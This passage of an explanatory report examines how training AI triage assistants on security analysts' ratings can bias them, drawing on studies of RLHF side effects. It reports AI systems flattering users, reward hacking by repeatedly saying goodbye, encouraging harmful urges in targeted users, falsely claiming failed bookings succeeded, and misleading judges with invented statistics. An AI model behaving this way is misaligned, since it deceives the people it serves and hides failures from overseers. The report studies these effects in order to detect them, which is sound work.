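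When analysts treat similar alerts differently, Chen and colleagues assume that they applied different standards or knew different things about the context. The prompt for revising the instructions tells the model to find what distinguishes the two alerts and turn it into a condition. This works well if one alert came from a test server and the other from a payment system. But if one analyst overlooked something, the model may still find a difference, such as which department owned the computer, and write a rule based on a coincidence. This could happen often, because the agreement studies found that much of the disagreement between analysts looks like error.

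Chen and colleagues tested the instructions on 150 later alerts from each of four types. The table gives averages over three runs. The share of harmless alerts closed is calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Type of alert | Recorded threats | Recall | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 100% | 34% of 84 |
| Theft of stored passwords | 19 | 100% | 47% of 131 |
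| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 100% | 98% of 145 |
| Suspicious programs | 60 | 80.7% | 76% of 90 |

For suspicious programs, the agent closed about 12 of the 60 recorded threats, even though its instructions had passed the test on past alerts. Two methods that learned from the same alerts without the rule did worse, with recall of 49% and 58%. The rule seems to help, but it can't guarantee how the agent will perform on future alerts.

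The perfect scores are also less certain than they look, because some are based on very few threats. With no misses among 66 threats, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 4%. It could be as high as 15% with no misses among 19 threats, and 45% with no misses among five.

For password theft, the system kept its perfect recall, but its accuracy fell from 91% on the past alerts to 54% on the later ones. Most of the harmless later alerts came from software that had not appeared in the earlier data, such as newly installed security programs. The agent escalated many of them, which wastes analysts' time but doesn't let an attack through.

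The rule cannot protect against threats that analysts never recorded. Suppose 50 of the 100 past alerts were attacks, and analysts escalated 40 of them and closed the other 10. Instructions that escalate only those 40 pass the test and match the analysts' decisions on all 100 alerts, but their true recall is 80%. Instructions that escalate all 50 attacks also pass, but match the analysts' decisions on only 90 alerts. The system picks the instructions with the highest agreement, so it chooses the ones that miss ten attacks.

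Chen and colleagues recommend checking a sample of the alerts that the agent closes after deployment. If a check finds a missed threat, the system writes new instructions from the latest records. These checks could find attacks that analysts had always missed, but only if the reviewers look more carefully than the original analysts did. Rebuilding from recent records keeps the instructions in line with current policy but drops older examples, so the rule no longer covers kinds of attack that don't appear in the latest records.

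### What a thumbs-up changes

Vendors rarely say in their documentation that a rating retrains a model. Ratings and comments more often go into an agent's memory or to the product's developers.

| Tool | What the analyst gives | What the vendor says happens |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot in Defender | "Confirm", "Off-target" or "Report" | Goes to Microsoft to improve the product |
| Microsoft Security Copilot agents | Feedback marked "For the agent" | Enters the agent's memory |
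| Microsoft Security Copilot agents | Feedback marked "To Microsoft" | Goes to the development team and stays out of the memory |
| Microsoft's alert triage agent | A changed verdict with a written reason | Enters the agent's memory if the analyst chooses; otherwise Microsoft keeps it only for auditing |
| Splunk's triage agent | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down with a short reason | Affects how the agent handles similar cases |
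| Intezer's triage service (2024) | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Leads to rules and exceptions for that customer, and potentially to changes in the core analysis |

The three buttons in Copilot in Defender appear on every response. Microsoft says it doesn't use customers' data to train the general-purpose models behind the product. However, its privacy documentation describes a setting that lets the company collect and review data to develop its own security models. Clicks from some customers may therefore contribute to training, but the documentation doesn't confirm this.

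Feedback stored in memory has a more direct effect. According to Microsoft's *Manage Security Copilot agents*, an agent considers this feedback on every later run until someone removes it. Analysts can also preview each of the triage agent's lessons before saving it. These lessons currently apply only to email alerts, and each supports one of two classifications, phishing or not malicious.

These lessons are probably one-sided. The agent closes the alerts it considers harmless, so analysts are much more likely to see its false alarms than its missed attacks, and most of their corrections will teach it to close more alerts. Microsoft also checks whether a new lesson conflicts with earlier ones. This keeps the lessons consistent, but if an earlier lesson is wrong, the check will flag a correct new one until someone reviews both.

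Splunk says that feedback "directly informs" how its agent handles similar cases, but doesn't say whether this happens through memory, training or changes by its staff. The written reason at least makes a thumbs-down easier to interpret, because an analyst can say whether the conclusion or the steps were wrong. The AI's recommendation is ready when the analyst opens the case, so the analyst has always had the chance to read it before giving a rating.

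The Intezer feature dates from February 2024. In *Real Time Feedback*, Tevet (2024) compares it to training a new outsourced SOC and recommends frequent ratings in the first few weeks. An exception for a company's own software could prevent many false alarms. But a mistaken thumbs-down on a correct warning could create an exception that hides the next attack of that kind, and Tevet doesn't say who checks for such mistakes.

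### The developers' case for expert feedback

Learning from analysts is useful because verdicts depend heavily on local knowledge, such as which macros the finance department uses, that no general-purpose model can have in advance. In REFINE, an agent without instructions matched the analysts' decisions on only 22% of past alerts about password theft, mostly because it escalated harmless ones. With instructions learned from the analysts' decisions, it matched 91% and still escalated every recorded threat.

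The people giving the feedback may also be better than the typical overloaded analyst. In *Inside the Human-AI Feedback Loop Powering CrowdStrike's Agentic Security*, CrowdStrike says that its specialists record their decisions and the reasons for them, and score the AI's decisions during real intrusions. The company says that these specialists and its threat hunters can recognise an intruder whose movements look like ordinary administration, which typical analysts are likely to miss. If so, their labels would supply examples of attacks that most SOCs miss. But CrowdStrike publishes no miss rate for these experts. It advertises 98% triage accuracy for its AI assistant, which a footnote defines as agreement with its own team.

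*SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that Tier 2 analysts under time pressure typically catch 85–90% of real attacks, citing only unspecified "SOC operational data". A model that copied these analysts exactly would miss 10–15% of attacks. Using it in an overloaded SOC could still be better than leaving most alerts unexamined, provided it doesn't close attacks that someone would otherwise have caught.

Bono's trial offers better evidence of a benefit, because it compared verdicts with each email's known classification. Analysts using Microsoft's agent improved their verdict accuracy by 77% relative to the control group and spent 53% more time on malicious emails. However, the trial did not test whether the agent improves by learning from analysts' corrections.

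Developers can also test triage tools without relying on analysts' verdicts. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity containing a known attack. They gave AI agents 1,247 of the resulting alerts, of which 225 belonged to the attack. Five standard designs missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. Agents often dismissed an attack because a search had returned nothing, without checking that they had looked in the right place. A new design, in which one agent challenges another's conclusion and a third decides, missed 3.1%.

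But recorded attacks may be too easy or too uniform. In this test, two detection rules for failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than the new design. Only two alerts involved an intruder gaining higher privileges, so the test provides little evidence about the attacks that analysts find hardest to recognise. Many SOCs would also record failed web requests as harmless if nothing came of them, so even an answer key built without analysts depends on someone deciding what counts as an attack.

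## Experiments and incidents with assistants trained on human ratings

Developers of general chatbots have trained on ratings for years and, unlike most security vendors, have described some of the results. Training on ratings has made chatbots more agreeable, more cheerful and sometimes more misleading. How much these effects would carry over to a SOC depends on what the raters can check and what else the training rewards.

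### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic: it tended to say what pleased users instead of what was accurate. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

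OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this reward and several other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no results from training the same update without the ratings, so it is uncertain how much they contributed to the sycophancy.

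OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour gave good results, but none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Such trials are partly judged by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn thumbs-ups was likely to pass. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

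In May 2025, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch even when user trials went well, and give more weight to hands-on testing. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

A security vendor could repeat the mistake by training an assistant on analysts' ratings and then judging the new version by its share of positive ratings. Measuring long-term satisfaction would help less in a SOC than with a chatbot, because an analyst who never learns of a missed attack stays satisfied with the assistant.

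### Training on heart reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) isolated the effect of one kind of rating. Users of Meta's chatbot can mark an answer with a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model on a million answers to predict which would get a heart, counting every answer without one as a negative example. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. All three were also rewarded for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3).

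| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers, approximately | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | none | −4% | −16% |
| Share of answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The hearts came from live users, with at least a million prompts for each version, so people did react more favourably to the new answers. Meta could also use the reward model to screen out versions that users would like less, because its predictions for ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts after release. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in their second week, though this doesn't show that the answers they hearted caused them to return.

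The rise in "bye" is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the developers wanted. People often give a heart to end a conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye over and over to users who had not finished. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

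Analysts may similarly tend to click thumbs-up as they close a case. If so, a reward model could learn to favour whatever the assistant writes in cases that close quickly. Follow-up questions such as "Did anyone authorise this login?" delay closure, so an assistant trained on those clicks might stop asking them.

Han and colleagues also found that the reward model gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom like them. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward. Overloaded analysts would similarly dislike being told that an alert needs an hour's investigation, so a developer would need a separate reward for saying so when it is true.

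### Behaviour aimed at particular users

The side effects in Meta's experiment were visible in the average answer, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that averages can hide much worse behaviour. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users simulated by language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to give more answers like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones.

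In one setting, users told the chatbot about harmful urges, such as a temptation to use drugs. The researchers made 98% of the users reward sensible advice and 2% reward encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and kept giving the others appropriate advice. It used background details in the conversation to tell the two groups apart, and the result held even when those details did not describe the users as gullible.

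This model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

Another setting is closer to security work, because the user couldn't see what the assistant had done. The assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the false claims stopped, but the assistant started to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

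These experiments show what training can do when ratings reward bad behaviour, but they don't measure how often real ratings reward it. Williams and colleagues' experiments did not involve real users, and they describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards.

The 2% result matters for a SOC if the assistant can tell who is rating it. Paid raters are usually anonymous to the model, so it can learn only what pleases them on average. But a security assistant may see the analyst's name, past cases and written corrections. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) proposes training on each user's past conversations and reactions to personalise the answers. An assistant trained this way could learn to escalate an alert for an analyst who investigates everything and play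 down the same alert for one who dislikes escalations. A vendor could check for this by submitting identical alerts from different analysts' accounts.

### Wrong answers that convince people

Raters may also reward a wrong answer because they can't tell it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can increase such mistakes. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model stands in for human raters.

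In one task, a small model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote Python programs. The researchers paid people to judge outputs from before and after training, with bonuses for correct judgments. The judges had three minutes to assess an answer, with the story available, and ten minutes to assess a program.

The time limits applied only to these judges. The training rewards came instead from a model of untimed human judgements, a model of people's preferences on Chatbot Arena (a website for comparing chatbots), and two simple tests for each program.

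| Training reward | Rise in share of outputs that judges approved | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before training | The same, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, untimed judgements | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the outputs' accuracy. With the first reward, the judges' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. The judges used the full three minutes both before and after the models were trained, so they hadn't become careless. The trained models backed wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations that sounded more plausible than before. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests that the judges wrote.

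A later critique found serious flaws in the training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published by ICLR Blogposts in December 2025 and based on work by Lukas Fluri and Aaryan Chandna, reports that the code cut stories averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to about 480 each. For roughly 87% of the questions, the remaining text wasn't enough to find the answer. The reward model never received any of the story, so it could score only how plausible an argument sounded.

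The critics repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and full stories for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They did not repeat the other two setups or the human judgements, and they don't dispute that training on human approval can reward misleading answers. But their results suggest that a sound setup would produce a much smaller effect than the original study found.

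An analyst in a SOC who rates a summary without opening the logs is in the same position as the reward model in the original experiment, which was not given the story. The original experiment may be the better guide if most ratings come from such analysts, and the corrected one if most come from analysts who check the evidence. Neither experiment tested this directly, because neither trained a model on the judgements of people who were short of time.

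### How training magnifies a slight preference

Many developers ask raters to compare two answers instead of rating one. Reward models usually learn from these comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If raters prefer A in 60% of comparisons, its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At 90%, the difference is about 2.2. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

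Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a slight preference in the comparisons can become a strong tendency in the assistant. In the idealised training they analyse, each answer's probability after training is its original probability times *e*^(*k* × *r*), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here *r* is the answer's reward, and *k* measures how strongly training favours high rewards.

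Suppose a user states a false belief, and the assistant initially agrees with it 30% of the time. Raters choose the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. If all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers get another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^*k*. The assistant then agrees 39% of the time when *k* is 1, 76% when it is 5 and 96% when it is 10.

The same mechanism can reduce sycophancy. If raters had chosen the correcting answer 60% of the time, training with a *k* of 5 would have cut agreement from 30% to about 5%. Whether agreement rises or falls depends on which answer raters prefer, and *k* determines the size of the change.

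Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several responses, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

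Developers can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the assistant agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement, but they didn't test how well it preserves the benefits of training. The penalty also requires software that can recognise agreement, which is difficult when an answer implies it without stating it.

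### Correcting for flipped comparisons

Raters sometimes pick the worse answer by mistake, which flips the label. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a common method that trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. A variant called robust DPO corrects for flips when the developer knows the probability η that a label is flipped. Let *L*(A over B) be the usual penalty when the label says that A is better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected penalty as

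[(1 − η) × *L*(A over B) − η × *L*(B over A)] / (1 − 2η)

This is the corrected loss from Natarajan and colleagues, with the miss rate and false-flag rate both set to the flip rate η. When η is 20%, the corrected loss for each comparison is 1.33 times the loss with the label as given, minus 0.33 times the loss with the label reversed. According to the guide, most real data has flip rates of 5–20%.

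Unequal error rates shift the cut-off in a model trained on verdicts, but they are less of a problem for comparisons. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that in comparisons they have the same effect as equal error rates, because the order of the answers is arbitrary. For example, if raters choose the answer on the left too often, swapping the positions at random turns this habit into random error. Swapping doesn't correct habits that concern the answers themselves, such as a preference for short ones.

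Training still works fairly well when labels are flipped at random or mostly on close calls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that the relationship predicted by its theory held even when chance variation in raters' choices had flipped a third of 300,000 labels, although more data may be necessary. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), a method that accounts for how strongly raters prefer an answer was robust to flips concentrated on close calls.

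Systematic flips are harder to correct. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, simulated raters whose true preferences were a weighted sum of an answer's features. They measured the angle between the true weights and the ones each method learned. A large angle means that the method gives some features too much importance compared with others. These are averages over flip rates from 10% to 40%, converted to degrees:

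| | Correct labels | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | Luo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 9° | 22° | 22° | 22° |
| Flips linked to an irrelevant feature | 9° | 34° | 34° | 32° |

Random flips shrink all the weights, and robust DPO partly restores their size. But it doesn't correct a wrong direction, because it treats every comparison alike. Luo and colleagues' method reverses individual labels that strongly conflict with the model's predictions, or gives them less weight. This improved the direction only slightly, probably because the predictions of a model that has already learned the raters' bias don't conflict with the biased labels. The researchers say their method needs an initial model whose direction is roughly right, and that even a minority of systematic flips can prevent this.

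Their method did much better in a test on a real language model, but all the label flips in that test were random. With 30% of labels flipped, answers from ordinary DPO beat those from a model trained on the unflipped labels 34.5% of the time. The figure was 40.0% for robust DPO and 55.1% for their method.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested the effect of flipping labels to favour shorter answers, a bias that busy analysts might well have. At flip rates of 20% and above, Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO. The paper's own method gives less weight to comparisons that the model could easily stop fitting after a small change to its parameters. Its accuracy fell gradually as flips increased and stayed the highest of the methods compared. Some methods can therefore limit the damage from a systematic bias, but a developer can't assume that a method designed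 for noisy labels will do so.

### Leaning towards "benign"

None of these studies trained a security assistant, so any conclusions about one are predictions. The first is that ratings from hurried analysts would teach it to call more alerts benign. In Bono's trial and in experiments with rare targets, people became less willing to report an attack. Ratings could add to this reluctance, because a "malicious" verdict means more work for the analyst, while a "benign" one lets them close the alert.

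Suppose analysts compare two assessments of a real attack, one calling it malicious and the other benign. Those who check the evidence correctly choose "malicious" 95% of the time, and those who don't check choose it 30% of the time. If analysts check 30% of cases, "malicious" wins 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 30%, or 49.5% of comparisons. "Benign" then earns a slightly higher reward, and training could magnify the difference. If analysts check more than 31% of cases, "malicious" earns the higher reward. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how a modest increase in checking can reverse what the assistant learns.

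Later outcomes could also reverse it. When an attack that the assistant called benign turns into an incident, the developer can add that case to the training data with a high weight. In the example the two assessments are almost tied, so a few confirmed incidents would be enough to change which one comes out ahead. This is the best reason to doubt the prediction, but it depends on someone discovering the attacks and tracing them to the alerts.

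A vendor can test for the bias by running the same known attacks, and harmless alerts that resemble them, through the assistant before and after an update. Suppose the assessment changes for 25 attacks, 20 from "malicious" to "benign" and five the other way. If the update had made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would occur in only about one in 250 tests. As in the experiments on people, the vendor can use the harmless alerts to tell whether the assistant has become less willing to call any alert malicious (a stricter criterion) or worse at distinguishing attacks from harmless alerts (lower sensitivity).

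### Repeating the analyst's first guess

An assistant trained on an analyst's ratings may learn to say yes when the analyst asks, "This looks like the finance macro again, can you confirm?" *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. It also cites experiments in which models agreed more when users sounded more certain, while claims of expertise made almost no difference. If this is right, a junior analyst who sounds sure would get about as much agreement as an equally confident senior one.

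In a SOC, the analyst who asks the question also rates the answer, which could make this worse. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that this arrangement produces more sycophancy than ratings from someone else, because people who hold a mistaken belief will prefer answers that share it. An assistant can also pick up a first guess without anyone typing it, as when Elastic's agents read how analysts closed earlier cases.

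On the other hand, the reward models in Shapira and colleagues' experiment favoured correction on most questions, and analysts have a stronger reason than most chatbot users to want the truth. A vendor could also collect ratings from experts who haven't seen the first guess. In the theory, training has little effect on answers that the assistant would almost never have given before training, so its answers about clear-cut attacks should be fairly safe from distortion.

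A vendor can test for sycophancy by submitting each alert three times: without an opinion, with a note that it looks benign, and with a note that it looks malicious. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends varying the user's stated position in this way, using questions with known answers, and scoring agreement separately from correctness. The logs should be enough to settle each test case, because otherwise an analyst's opinion is real evidence and the assistant would be right to consider it. The vendor should also test the model as it was before training on ratings, because Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how much sycophancy models already learn from ordinary text.

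Asking a neutral question may help in the meantime. In the experiments on certainty, rewording a statement as a question reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. It is therefore safer for an analyst to ask "What started PowerShell on this laptop?" than to ask the model for confirmation.

### Brief, confident summaries that omit doubt

A busy analyst has good reason to prefer a short summary, but the assistant may shorten it by leaving out what it couldn't establish. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%. In one set of tests, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). Williams and colleagues' booking assistant stopped mentioning failed bookings because users had penalised it for mentioning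 them. In triage, the equivalent would be an assistant writing "no further activity found" when the log search had failed.

Developers can prevent some of this if they know what to measure. Han and colleagues kept their reward model from favouring answers for their length, and the average length changed by only about 2%. But a program can count words far more easily than it can detect a missing caveat. The corrected version of Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests that raters who check the evidence could provide a training signal for including caveats. A separate reward for answers that report gaps could reinforce it.

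A vendor can test whether the assistant reports missing evidence by taking alerts for which one log is essential, making the search of that log fail, and counting how many summaries mention the failure. It can also compare the assistant's stated confidence with its accuracy. If summaries with a stated confidence of 95% are right only 80% of the time, and the gap has grown since the last round of training, the ratings have probably been rewarding overconfidence.

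### Neglecting rare attacks

Suppose a SOC gets 10,000 alerts a day, one alert in 100,000 comes from a particular attack technique, and analysts rate 5% of the summaries. The SOC will then collect about one rating for that technique every 200 days, so a reward model has to generalize from ratings of similar alerts. If the attack imitates routine administration, most of those alerts are harmless, and the model will probably give high scores to summaries that call the attack harmless too.

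Methods that correct for noisy labels could make this worse. If an expert correctly rates one of these rare attacks, the rating conflicts with what the model has learned from similar alerts. Luo and colleagues' method treats that kind of conflict as a sign of a flipped label. In their language-model experiment, at least half of the comparisons that the method marked as suspect had correct labels. A developer who uses such a method should exempt ratings that an investigation has confirmed.

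The main reason for optimism is that the assistant learns about attacks from more than ratings. A general-purpose model has read about many rare techniques before anyone rates its work, and the usual penalty for moving far from its starting point helps to preserve that knowledge. Specialists such as CrowdStrike's threat hunters can also contribute examples. Williams and colleagues found that consistent feedback from 2% of users was enough to teach the model to treat them differently. Consistent, correct feedback on a small group of attacks might work too, though 2% is 2,000 times as common as the technique in the example.

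To detect this kind of neglect, the vendor needs a separate miss rate for each technique. Thirty varied replays of a technique are a reasonable start, but even if the assistant catches all 30, its true miss rate could be as high as 10%. The vendor should include techniques that have never appeared in the ratings, and compare the results with those of the model before training. If the trained assistant misses attacks that the original model caught, training on the feedback has caused it to overlook them.
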